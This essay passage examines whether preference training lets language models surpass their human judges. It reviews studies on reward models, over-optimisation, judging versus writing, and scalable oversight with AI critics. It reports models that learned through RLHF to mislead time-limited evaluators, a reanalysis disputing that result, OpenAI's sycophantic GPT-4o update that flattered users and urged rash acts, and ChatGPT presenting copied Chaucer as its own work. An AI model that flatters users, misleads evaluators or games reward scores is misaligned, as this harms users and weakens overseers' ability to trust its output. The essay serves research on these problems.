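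WebGPT had won 69% of its comparisons with top Reddit answers five years earlier, but its judges were asked which answer was more useful to the person who had posted the question. People may find an answer useful without wanting to endorse it. Zhang and colleagues also found that models added more explicit reasoning when asked to write a popular answer, whereas the real answers with the most votes tended to have more emotion and more memorable phrasing. When the models rewrote their answers with less explanation, the new versions won 67.4% of the time, though with so few pairs the improvement could be due to chance.

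People still preferred human writing in a study of role-play. Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, used a simulated negotiation from a company that sells communication training. At each of 23 points, participants chose the other character's next line from two options, one from the company's script and one from a version of Meta's Llama 3. Each of the 38 participants judged about half of the conversation. The scripted line won at 20 of the 23 points. The share who chose the model's line ranged from 5% to 68% across the points.

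When the participants rated the lines separately, the model's lines and the script's got similar average ratings for overall quality, but the model's ratings fell as the conversation went on and the script's rose. The trainee's lines also came from the script, and its writers presumably made them fit their own version of the other character, which would put the model at a growing disadvantage.

Lu and colleagues had fine-tuned Llama 3 to imitate 90 of the company's best scenarios, but it still failed to match a professional script, much as the imitation models fell short of Reddit users and WebGPT's demonstrators. The result does not show that people still write better role-play than AI can, because Llama 3 was far from the strongest model available in 2025.

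### What preference training contributed

To find out what preference training adds, researchers have to compare the same model with and without it. The early projects did this, but the later ones mostly compared people with a finished product such as GPT-5.4. When such a product did better than an accountant, any part of its training could have helped.

| Study | Who did the human work | Who judged | Same model with and without preference training? |
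|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Reddit users | Contractors | Yes |
| Nakano and colleagues | Contractors | Contractors from the same pool | Yes |
| Ouyang and colleagues | No direct contest with people | Contractors | Yes |
| GDPval | Experienced professionals | Professionals in the same occupation | No |
| Pal Chowdhury and colleagues | People with teaching experience | People with teaching experience | No |
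| Miletić and Falk | Scientists, before AI editing | Scientists | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Internet users | Annotators | No |
| Lu and colleagues | Professional scriptwriters | Mostly graduates, not chosen for expertise | No |

In studies that isolate the effect of preference training, models beat Reddit users comfortably and beat contractors narrowly when given 64 attempts. Models have also beaten experts, but in studies that don't isolate that effect. Alexandr Wang predicts that models can go "far beyond" human ability because people are good critics. Supporting his prediction would need an experiment that isolates the effect of preference training and shows models beating experts.

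### Fifty authors' books

One recent study did change a single part of a model's training, but that part was imitation, not learning from preferences. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon asked writers with graduate training in creative writing to produce passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did the same from written instructions. Then 159 readers compared the passages without knowing who or what had written them. Some readers had the same training as the writers, and the rest were members of the public.

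The expert readers strongly preferred the human passages, with an odds ratio of 0.13 for writing quality (1 would mean no preference, and lower values favour the human writers). Members of the public had no such clear preference. One would expect this pattern if the assistants' preference training had relied on annotators with ordinary tastes, although the study did not test that explanation.

The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning to train ChatGPT on each author's complete works, with the novels as demonstrations. The experts now preferred the model's passages, with an odds ratio of 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for closeness to the author's style. The public's preferences moved in the same direction. Much of the change seems to have come from removing the clichés and other habits that made the earlier passages recognisable as AI writing.

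This result is consistent with the premise that imitation cannot take a model above the level of its examples. The model learned from award-winning authors and competed with people imitating them, so it could win without writing as well as the authors. ChatGPT had also had preference training before the researchers fine-tuned it, and they did not test a model without that training. But the result weakens the practical case for relying on judges. Expert readers had preferred trained writers' work to that of preference-trained assistants, and a better set of examples reversed that preference.

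## Is human judgment the reason that preference training works?

Training on people's comparisons can produce a model that outperforms the people who wrote its examples, as WebGPT did by a small margin. We would expect this if people judge better than they write. But preference training differs from imitation in several other ways that might explain the result, and its success supports the psychological claim only if they don't.

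The ceiling argument also depends on premise 3, that imitation cannot take a model above the level of its examples.

### Weak players, stronger chess

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this with chess. They trained small language models to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess. One model was trained only on games by players rated 1000 or below, and two others had limits of 1300 and 1500. The training data gave the moves and results as text, without the rules or any information about who played well. Each model then played 300 games against a chess program. The models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, higher than any player they had learned from.

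They did this only at a low "temperature", a setting that controls how a model chooses among possible moves:

chance of choosing a move ∝ (probability the model gives it)^(1/temperature)

Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move, while the rest split evenly among six blunders. A model that has learned these habits perfectly will find the best move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, 73% of the time at 0.5, and every time near zero. Choosing the most popular move works like a vote among the players and, as with Condorcet's judges, removes mistakes that differ from player to player.

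Zhang and colleagues also proved that, if all the teachers face the same positions, a model that copies their habits exactly, at a temperature of 1, cannot do better on average than the best of them. So premise 3 holds for such a model but can fail for one that always makes the most popular choice.

Voting has a limit, however. The model with a rating cap of 1500 did not play above that rating. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player does not play like a 2000 player who does. In common positions, the stronger players' moves also varied less, so there were fewer individual errors to cancel out. If hardly any of the players can see a good plan, it will lose the vote. Zhang and colleagues say their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not devise.

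Some of the same researchers later studied other ways a model can outperform its teachers (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*). They trained GPT-2, an old language model, on paragraphs that simulated experts wrote about a fictional world. When each expert was right about only 20% of the facts and made random mistakes about the rest, a model trained on paragraphs from 100 experts answered over 80% of questions correctly.

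Real people often share misconceptions, which a vote would preserve. But a model can still do better than any of the people it learned from if they write mostly about what they know. Lawyers write more about law than chemists do, so the most common answer to a legal question may well come from lawyers. A model might also combine facts from different people. If one expert knows which company a woman works for and another knows which city that company is in, the model could name the city she works in, although neither expert could.

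Premise 3 is therefore too strong. Imitation seems to be limited by the writers' combined knowledge, not by the best single writer. A crowd of annotators probably knows enough chemistry to correct every line of the periodic-table poem. It is less clear that a vote would improve the style, since the most common next word may be a cliché. Preference training supports the ceiling argument only if it takes a model beyond the writers' combined ability, which is much harder than beating a typical writer.

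### Learning what to avoid

Unlike demonstrations, comparisons show a model what not to do as well as what to do. Goldberg (2023) argues in an online essay that this makes them more powerful in theory. A careless teacher can mislead a student by leaving out important examples, but the omissions matter less if the student can try an answer and hear that it is wrong. A model that has seen only correct poems about the first ten elements might learn to list ten elements in any order that rhymes. An annotator can correct this mistake by rejecting one of its poems for putting boron before beryllium.

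Goldberg gives more weight to an argument from a talk by John Schulman of OpenAI. Suppose an annotator writes the correct answer to a question about an obscure chemist. Imitating that answer teaches the model to use information it already has, but if it lacks the information, it learns to answer confidently without a basis and may do the same with other questions. The annotator cannot see which facts the model has learned. When people score the model's own answers instead, made-up answers usually get low scores, and the model can learn to say "I don't know".

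Goldberg thinks this argument "provably holds", but it is less decisive than that. A developer could first ask the model each question, then write "I don't know" as the demonstration wherever the model gets it wrong. Scoring also can't reward "I don't know" if the model never says it, so Goldberg recommends starting with some demonstrations anyway.

Neither argument requires people to judge better than they write. An annotator who could have written the correct answer can also reject a wrong one. Goldberg even suggests replacing the human judge with a program that checks whether the model's answer means the same thing as a correct answer written by a person. The model would then get negative feedback with writing as the only human input. Goldberg offers reasoning but no experiment, so it remains unclear how much of preference training's success this explains.

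### Practice on its own work

A model learning to imitate a poem predicts each word from the annotator's previous words, but when it writes a poem itself, it has to continue from its own. If it has a 1% chance at each word of writing something unlike anything in the demonstrations, it has a 63% chance of doing so within 100 words. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) describes the same problem in models that carry out tasks. These models are trained on experts' actions but never on the results of other actions, so they do not learn to recover from mistakes.

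In preference training, people judge what the model wrote, including its recoveries from its own mistakes. This could improve the model even if annotators judge no better than they write. They could also help in a similar way by correcting the model's drafts, which would test their ability to write. But a language model cannot normally go back and delete a bad word, so it may have fewer chances to recover than a robot does.

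### More lessons for the money

Preference training may also work partly because, as Karpathy argued, the same money buys more comparisons than demonstrations.

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that the same judges can produce much more data with a different tool. Experts spent 21 minutes giving feedback with an ordinary tool for comparing pairs and another 21 with one for comparing groups. With the second tool, they made 87% more comparisons and had a slightly lower error rate (10.8% instead of 12.8%). It also led to a better-trained system in seven of ten sessions, but that could easily happen by chance.

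If price is what matters, though, the case for AI judges is even stronger than the case for human ones. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared human preference data with AI-generated preference data that cost the same. The AI data gave good results for $200–400. Human data caught up on helpfulness only when the budget was about a hundred times larger, and never caught up on summarisation. One widely used set of human comparisons was also much worse than another, even after the usual cleaning.

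Human judgment may still be necessary, because a model that generates preference data may have learned its preferences from people. But once such a model exists, collecting more human comparisons may be a poor use of money.

### A model that judges its own stories

After pretraining, a model may already be able to write well but do so only some of the time. Feedback would then make its good answers more common without teaching it anything new. This is consistent with selection, which can reward only drafts that the model writes. This possibility challenges the psychological claim only if the model can pick out its good answers without people.

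*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with short stories. The researchers used an unchanged copy of a small language model, Qwen3-4B, as the judge. The model they were training wrote several stories for each prompt, and the judge compared every pair. A story's reward was the share of the other stories it beat. The judge began with one written criterion, such as whether the plot had a clear structure, and received another every 100 training steps. The newest criterion always counted for half the reward.

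Three professional annotators then each read 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story to the original model's 70.5% of the time, although the training had used no human comparisons. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

Motwani and colleagues also worked out how much a judge gains by choosing between two stories:

expected gain = average difference in quality × (chance of choosing the better story − 1/2)

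If two stories typically differ by 2 points and the judge picks the better one 70% of the time, the chosen story will be 0.4 points better than average. The full calculation gives more weight to mistakes about large differences. It is much like the breeders' formula, and it applies whether the judge is a person or a machine.

Selection also had limits. An AI judge preferred the trained model's stories to those of a 14-billion-parameter model, more than three times the size, only 27.9% of the time, though that was up sharply from 1.8% before training.

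People were still involved, because someone had to write the criteria. The original model had also been trained to follow instructions, which may have given it some of people's taste. A cleaner test would use a judge that had only been pretrained. Even so, the experiment shows that a model can improve its writing, by human standards, without new human choices.

### The cure for Blue Striped Axzazari

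Davidson and colleagues studied how models become better at judging answers than producing them. They invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and trained eight language models on ten sentences stating each fact. Throughout training, they asked the models to name the cure and, separately, to say whether a proposed cure was correct.

All eight models learned to check the facts before they could produce them, though the gap usually closed with more training. When the models then learned unrelated facts, they soon lost the ability to name the cure, but their ability to check it declined more slowly. When the training sentences gave a new cure in place of the old one, without indicating that the old one was now wrong, the models named the new cure but accepted both as correct.

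Leading models also showed the pattern on real facts. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave the right score for 50% of basketball games from around 2013. When asked whether a given score was right, it accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time, an average of 84%. A model could reach that average by recognizing 68% of the scores and guessing on the rest, so guessing explains about half of the apparent 34-point gap between judging scores and producing them.

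Davidson and colleagues point out that the results resemble the difference between recall and recognition in people. We can learn little from either about choosing between two good poems.

### Why a reward model helps

Some developers skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on people's comparisons. Training a reward model first usually works better, even though skipping it should in theory lose nothing, because the reward model gets all its information from the same comparisons.

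Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, tried to explain this. They proved that the two methods give the same result under idealised conditions, one of which is that the reward model and the assistant can represent the same preferences. They then compared the methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using the same human comparisons, starting model and training algorithm for both. In the version with a reward model, the assistant wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the assistant learned to prefer the top one to the bottom one. With GPT-4o as the judge, the reward model raised the win rate by about 10–12 percentage points, whether the researchers used all of the comparisons or only some.

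They considered several explanations:

| Why might the reward model help? | What Swamy and colleagues did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps the assistant closer to its starting point | Used the same restraint in both methods | The advantage remained |
| More practice summaries make learning easier | Nearly tripled the amount of practice | Almost no improvement |
| It makes better use of varied data | Used summaries from only one model | The advantage remained |
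| It copes better with unfamiliar summaries | Tested it on familiar ones too | It was better on both, which still needed explaining |

They also doubted that practice on the assistant's own summaries could be the full explanation, because the reward model that scores this practice has learned only what was in the original comparisons.

They favour the explanation that judging summaries is simpler to learn than writing them. They compare the two tasks to judging and finding routes through a maze. A model that judges routes has to learn only that a good route reaches the exit without going through a wall, while a model that produces them has to learn which way to turn at every junction. If the reward model finds a simple rule that fits people's choices, the assistant only has to look for ways of writing that satisfy the rule. Consistent with this, a reward model much smaller than the assistant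 picked summaries about as well as one the same size as the assistant.

The explanation also makes the risky prediction that the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard to learn as writing. To test this, Swamy and colleagues first asked for two-word summaries, which are much simpler to produce, and the advantage fell to about one percentage point at most. They then scored full summaries by how closely the words matched a particular human summary. To judge by that standard, a model has to have learned the human summary, so it could write it out. The reward model gave no advantage in this test.

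These tests make the explanation fairly convincing for summaries, though the researchers acknowledge that the other factors may contribute. But both methods learned from the same human comparisons, so the study cannot show that comparisons teach more than demonstrations. And a simple rule such as "prefer the longer summary" can be very easy to learn without being good.

### Why a gap in models is not a gap in people

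Judging could be easier for models than writing even if people could not rank two pieces of writing that are both better than their own.

The causes may also differ. Davidson and colleagues suggest that checking is easier for models partly because a verdict can be a single token, while an answer is a series of tokens, any of which can be wrong. This cause comes from how language models produce text. Models also do not always judge better than they write, as West and colleagues found when they tested GPT-4.

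If models are also better at judging answers than at producing them, that may even weaken the case for human judgment. The better a model is at picking out its own good answers, the less its improvement depends on the people who trained it.

In some fields, developers can train a model by trial and error without any judge of quality. *Compete Then Collaborate* (2026) compares two ways of training a coding model on the same set of problems. When the model imitated solutions by stronger AI systems, its score on competition problems fell from 5.9% to 2.9%. When it wrote its own programs and got a reward if they passed automatic tests, its score rose to a peak of 8.8% and ended at 7.4%. These percentages would fit a test of 68 problems, with four solved before training, two after imitation, and five or six with rewards, so the differences may be partly luck.

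People still had to decide what a correct program should do, but the rewards did not depend on anyone's taste. Trial and error with feedback can therefore work without a human judge. People's comparisons may still help with poetry, which no program can test.

### The decisive experiment

Suppose 200 people each spend 20 paid hours writing answers and 20 paid hours comparing a model's answers. Half of them write first, and nobody compares answers to a request they have written about. The experimenters start with a pretrained model with no preference training and give it a few demonstrations by other people so that it can answer requests. They then train one copy on the 200 people's demonstrations and another on their comparisons. They tune the first copy carefully and run it at a low temperature so that it benefits from averaging.

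Independent experts then score both copies' answers without knowing where each answer came from. They also score the best answers that the 200 people can write when they have plenty of time. The experts should not come from the same group as the annotators, because people in that group might all favor answers for being long or confident.

If the copy trained on comparisons won, that would show that an hour of comparing is worth more than an hour of writing, but not why. The experimenters would need further copies to separate the explanations:

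| Change to the training | If this copy does as well as the one trained on comparisons |
|---|---|
| People correct the model's drafts instead of comparing them | Working on the model's own mistakes may be enough |
| People make only as many comparisons as they wrote demonstrations | The low price of comparisons is not the reason |
| The pretrained model makes the comparisons | People's judgment is not needed |
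| A coin flip replaces people's choice whenever both answers are better than that person's best work | Ranking above one's own level is not needed |

The coin-flip copy tests the ceiling argument most directly. If people can rank answers that are better than their own, removing their choices between such answers should stop the model from improving much beyond their level. Finding the right comparisons to replace would be expensive, because the experts would have to score the answers in a large number of them.

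Nobody seems to have run this experiment with a language model. WebGPT came close, but the same pool of people also judged the results. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) covers one part of the experiment's design, the trade-off between supervised and preference-based training when money is limited.

Robotics research has come closer to having the same people both demonstrate and judge. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) describes a study in which each participant trained a robot arm twice, once with five demonstrations and once with a mixture of demonstrations and comparisons. According to *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), participants rated the robot trained with the mixture as significantly better at the task. But no one trained a robot on comparisons alone, and the participants rated robots they had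 trained themselves.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports a study with a known standard of quality, the number of points each colour of tile was worth in a simple game. Participants saw these values. For each set of values, they gave five demonstrations and made five comparisons, from which an AI system had to work out the values. During the demonstrations, the game moved six steps a second and kept sliding in the same direction if the player did not react in time, so a bad demonstration might only mean that the player reacted too slowly.

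## When does human judgment stop tracking quality?

Players of the tile game could see what each colour was worth, but annotators have no list of values to check answers against. Once a model has trained on their preferences for a while, it is hard to tell whether they still prefer the better answers. The fifth premise of the ceiling argument is that they do. This premise could fail if judges reward mistakes they would have caught with more time or care, or if the work is so far beyond them that more time would not help.

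### Scores that rise while quality falls

Suppose a model's answers vary independently in accuracy and in how confident they sound, and judges give confidence half as much weight as accuracy. If a developer keeps the highest-scoring answer out of 16, accuracy rises by about 1.6 standard deviations and confidence by about 0.8. The judges' scores are useful up to this point. Once the answers use everything the model has learned, however, they can't become more accurate, but they can always sound more confident. From then on, scores rise only because the answers, including the wrong ones, sound more confident.

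A judge's scores can stop tracking quality without any attempt to deceive the judge. Reddy and Karmakar told a language model to inflate an AI judge's scores for its programs, and the model failed. But when they selected the programs the judge scored highest from honest attempts, the scores were far higher than the programs deserved.

Training can keep raising a model's score after it has stopped improving quality, which researchers call over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton first measured this carefully in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human comparisons would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of people and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of its choices. They then trained language models to score highly with the smaller reward models,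 and also tried picking the top-scoring answer from as many as 60,000. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

For picking the best of many answers, this curve fitted the results well:

true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the original model would usually write. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard way to compare two sets of probabilities. The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how soon it turns down. At twice the peak's distance, the true score is back where it started. But d grows very slowly with the number of answers to choose from. If the peak came at 54 answers, the whole gain would be lost only at about 440,000. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further, because each step starts from the model that the last step produced.

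Random errors in a reward model would make quality rise more slowly than the scores suggest, but under the usual bell-curve assumptions they could not make quality fall. Gao and colleagues think quality falls mainly because some features go with it only up to a point. If the longer answers in the training data are usually better, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and training then produces answers longer than any in that data. In other experiments, they had seen models write very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

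Skipping the reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar curve for models trained directly on comparisons, with GPT-4 judging the results. Correcting for length during training did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

More comparisons do help, though with steeply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a limit on how much a model can gain from a given number of them:

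gain ≤ spread of quality × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

M is the number of comparisons, p is the share of the compared answers that are relevant to a new prompt, and K is a limit on how far training may move the model. A developer who raises K without collecting more comparisons eventually gains nothing and risks over-optimisation. Increasing the comparisons from a thousand to a million roughly doubles the logarithm, which raises the limit by only about 40%. The formula's shape closely matched the results of experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, which again used a large reward model in place of people.

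The proof puts no upper limit on how much a model could improve with enough comparisons, but it assumes that quality alone decides which answer a judge is more likely to choose. If a judge also prefers confident answers, this assumption fails, and more comparisons would then teach the reward model the judge's mistake more exactly.

Fresh comparisons, like those Meta collected every week for Llama 2, have the same limitation. Gao and colleagues calculate that they should reduce the damage from unfamiliar answers, because the reward model keeps training on the assistant's latest answers. But fresh comparisons don't correct annotators' mistakes. Gao and colleagues say their experiments leave out cases where people choose something that only appears to be what they want, such as a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

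### Three minutes to check an answer

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether people make this kind of mistake. Evaluators judged a model's answers from before and after its preference training, on tasks with an answer key.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. The 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, so a typical reader could read only about a fifth of one in that time. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

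Wen and colleagues trained one reading model with a reward model based on general chat comparisons, and another with a reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing two easy tests. They chose this reward because the students had mostly relied on a few easy tests in a pilot study.

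| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general comparisons | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were barely more accurate after training, but people approved them more often. In the second row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

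Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll examined the code and report in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that the training was less ordinary than it looked. In the reading task, the program had cut each story so severely that, by GPT-4o's estimate, too little text remained to answer 86–88% of the questions. The reward model saw none of the story. A model trained under those conditions can learn to sound right but not to be right. When the three reran the training, the model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

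They then repeated the version with general comparisons, using a newer model with room for the full story. They also gave the story to the reward model and let the newer model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they restored the cuts but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but, unlike with the original model, did not fall as the reward rose. They reran only this setting and did not repeat the tests with people. The cuts affected about a third of the programming problems, and the researchers would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect there.

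The original team replied, in a section of *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that many developers shorten texts this way, and that they had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. Withholding the story makes the study weaker evidence about normal preference training. But annotators who lack the time or knowledge to check an answer are in much the same position as a reward model that has not read the story, and the ceiling argument relies on annotators judging work that is beyond them.

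### The update that users liked

Flattery is a fault that almost anyone can understand. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

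The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward, which had limited flattery, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. Because OpenAI released the changes together, we can't tell from its account how much of the problem came from the ratings.

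A single flattering answer is pleasant and may do no harm. The harm comes from getting many of them, or from acting on one, such as by quitting a job because it called the plan brilliant. A thumbs-up given a few seconds after reading cannot reflect either harm. OpenAI's trial with a small number of users had the same weakness because it also measured whether people liked the answers, which they did. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users and later called this "the wrong call".

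ChatGPT's users are not paid annotators, and an annotator reading a stranger's conversation has less reason to enjoy the flattery. But the case shows that a developer may not discover a shared mistake by asking more people the same question. The testers noticed something because they had spent longer with the model and were comparing it with a written description of how it should behave.

### Whitman and the rhyming quatrain

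It is harder to say when people have misjudged a poem. In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published experiments with 50 poems by ten famous poets, from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky, and 50 by ChatGPT. They asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) for short poems in the style of each poet and used the first five for each. People rated poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty, rhythm and profundity. Smithsonian Magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare* reports that people who were told nothing about the poems' origins rated ChatGPT's higher on average.

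Most of the participants seldom read poetry. Porter and Machery suggest that they liked ChatGPT's poems partly because the poems were easier to understand. In a companion experiment, where people guessed which poems were by a human, they were more likely to complain that a poem made no sense if it was by a human than if it was by ChatGPT.

*ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, reports that nearly all of ChatGPT's poems have four-line stanzas with simple rhymes and a regular beat, whichever poet they were supposed to imitate. One of the exceptions was the opening of the *Canterbury Tales*, which ChatGPT had copied and presented as its own imitation of Chaucer. Davis thinks it is close to an objective truth that Whitman's poem is better than ChatGPT's imitation, but adds that it may be perfectly reasonable to prefer the imitation, which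 is cheerful and shallow. He also suspects that more accessible poets, such as Robert Frost or Rudyard Kipling, would have done better.

If Davis is right about the quality of the poems, the result is awkward for Hume, who thought that people treat tastes as equal only when two works are close in quality. These readers preferred poems that a critic would consider far worse. The result is also worse for the ceiling argument than chance performance would have been. Training on guesses doesn't push a model in any consistent direction, but training on the choices of judges who consistently prefer easy verse will lead it away from poetry like Whitman's.

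The experiment did not compare models with and without preference training, so it does not show that training made ChatGPT write like this. The problem is also not new. In the 1920s the critic I. A. Richards gave students 13 poems without the poets' names. According to George Orwell, some praised bombast by Alfred Noyes and sneered at a sonnet by John Donne. To call such preferences mistakes, a developer has to trust some other judges more.

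### Is judging generally easier than making?

Readers can learn to enjoy Donne, and an evaluator with an hour can read the whole passage, but an assistant might produce research that nobody can assess with confidence. Jan Leike, who worked on this problem at OpenAI, argues in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that people can still supervise such work because evaluation is easier than generation in many fields.

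Some of Leike's examples come from mathematics and computing, where finding a solution often seems to take far more work than checking one. Others come from daily life. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match they could never play in. Buyers can compare two smartphones without knowing how to build either, and employers can judge an employee's work in much less time than the work took.

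Academic research is the most relevant case for work at the edge of what people understand. Leike estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, takes at least 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet separate committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. But they would agree 62.5% of the time even if each accepted a quarter of the papers at random. The 77% figure also measures agreement, not validity, so it would be just as high if all the reviewers shared a bias toward fashionable topics.

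John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replies that examples like these are a biased sample. The famous examples from computing belong to a class of problems that computer scientists defined by how easy their solutions are to check. Outside that class, checking a solution can be harder than producing one. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop.

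Wentworth also interprets the evidence from shops differently. Buyers notice some qualities of a product and miss others, and manufacturers have little reason to improve what buyers miss. For example, a portable air conditioner with a single hose cools the air in front of it but blows some of the room's air outdoors, which draws warm air in through gaps elsewhere. The owner feels a cold breeze and may never learn how much of the cooling was wasted. A company that pays a contractor for code has the same problem with security holes, because the program can run perfectly until someone breaks in.

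Critics of Wentworth reply that this shows only that judging is hard, not that it is harder than making, since building a better air conditioner would still take more work than finding the fault. They add that a judge can reject anything that is hard to check and ask for simpler code or for another program that clearly halts.

The first answer is a fair defence of Leike's slogan but not of the ceiling argument. An inspector might find it much easier to assess a bridge than to design one and still approve a bridge that falls down. Training needs a judge who can pick the better of two excellent pieces of work more often than not, and judging can be easier than making without being that accurate. Refusing work that is hard to check is more promising, though the developer gives up any good work that cannot be put in a checkable form.

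Leike concedes much of what Wentworth says. Signing one's own name is easier than telling whether someone else's signature is genuine. Shops sell many food supplements that do not work, because buyers have no laboratory to test them. Leike also warns that work designed to deceive a judge may be much harder to assess, and that if people are afraid to run a suspicious program, writing their own could be easier than finding its hidden flaw.

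Leike's account fits qualities that people can notice in ordinary use or check with a simple test, and Wentworth's fits faults that stay hidden until long after the judge has decided. Most tasks involve both. Users can easily tell whether a program is fast but not whether it is secure. Advice about a rash can be obviously clear and kind but wrong in a way that only a dermatologist would notice. Preference training rewards the qualities judges can see, so each round can make the advice clearer and kinder without improving the diagnosis.

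### Experts and critics

Using expert judges can help, but it doesn't guarantee accurate judgments. When Chakrabarty and colleagues compared ChatGPT's imitations of novelists with those of trained writers, expert readers noticed faults that the public missed. But in Wen and colleagues' study, programmers who could test the code still approved almost half of the wrong programs after the model was trained.

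In a 2024 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike said that developers will eventually have no better experts to hire. He described an OpenAI experiment that simulates this situation by having a small model label the training data for a larger one. The larger model became noticeably more accurate than the small one on ordinary language tasks, but barely more accurate at predicting which of two answers people prefer. Leike took this as some evidence that preference training alone will not keep working once models are better than their judges. However, human judges may differ from a small model, and Leike thought that annotators at the time could usually tell whether an answer was good.

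AI can also help the judges. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write critiques, and people who read them found 50% more flaws than they found alone. In the essay, Leike was encouraged that such a weak model helped on a task that was not hard for people, though he wondered whether the annotators had been careless. The team also compared how well the model could detect flaws with how well it could point them out, because a large gap would mean the critiques left out many flaws the model could detect. The gap was small, but it did not shrink in larger models.

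A critic that finds more flaws may not help people rank answers better, because it can list ten trivial faults in an excellent answer and miss the one that ruins the other. The talk covers a later project that tested this in programming. People inserted bugs into ChatGPT's code and recorded them, and a critic model trained on these examples missed far fewer such bugs than ChatGPT did. The researchers then asked people to judge whether programs were correct, without letting them run the code. Leike called the result "a resounding maybe". People who had the critic's help were right more often on average, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

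A critic that learns from people's ratings of its critiques could also go wrong in the same way as the assistant, by learning to write objections that sound penetrating. Inserting bugs on purpose reduces this risk because the researchers know where the bugs are, but planted bugs may not resemble the ones a model makes by itself.

Another approach trains the model to write answers that are easier to check. In an experiment with school mathematics problems, researchers trained one model to write correct solutions, another to write wrong solutions that looked correct, and a small third model to tell them apart. As training went on, people who had 45 seconds to check a solution became more accurate and took less time. When the researchers trained a model only to get the right answer, people became worse at checking its solutions. The model trained to be easy to check probably solved fewer problems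 than it would have with ordinary training. This approach follows the advice to refuse what is hard to check, and it worked at least for school-level problems.

### Seventeen million lines

In mathematics, a computer can sometimes do all the checking. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The first version had 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. At two seconds a line and 40 hours a week, a person would need about four and a half years to read it. On 21 November, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in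 *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Lean relies on a fairly small core program that accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps by fixed rules, so flattery has no effect on it, as Reddy and Karmakar point out about proof checkers. Nobody has to judge the argument by eye, and it doesn't matter whether the people involved could have found it. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the final theorem is the Riemann hypothesis, but for that they only have to read its statement and definitions, not 17 million lines.

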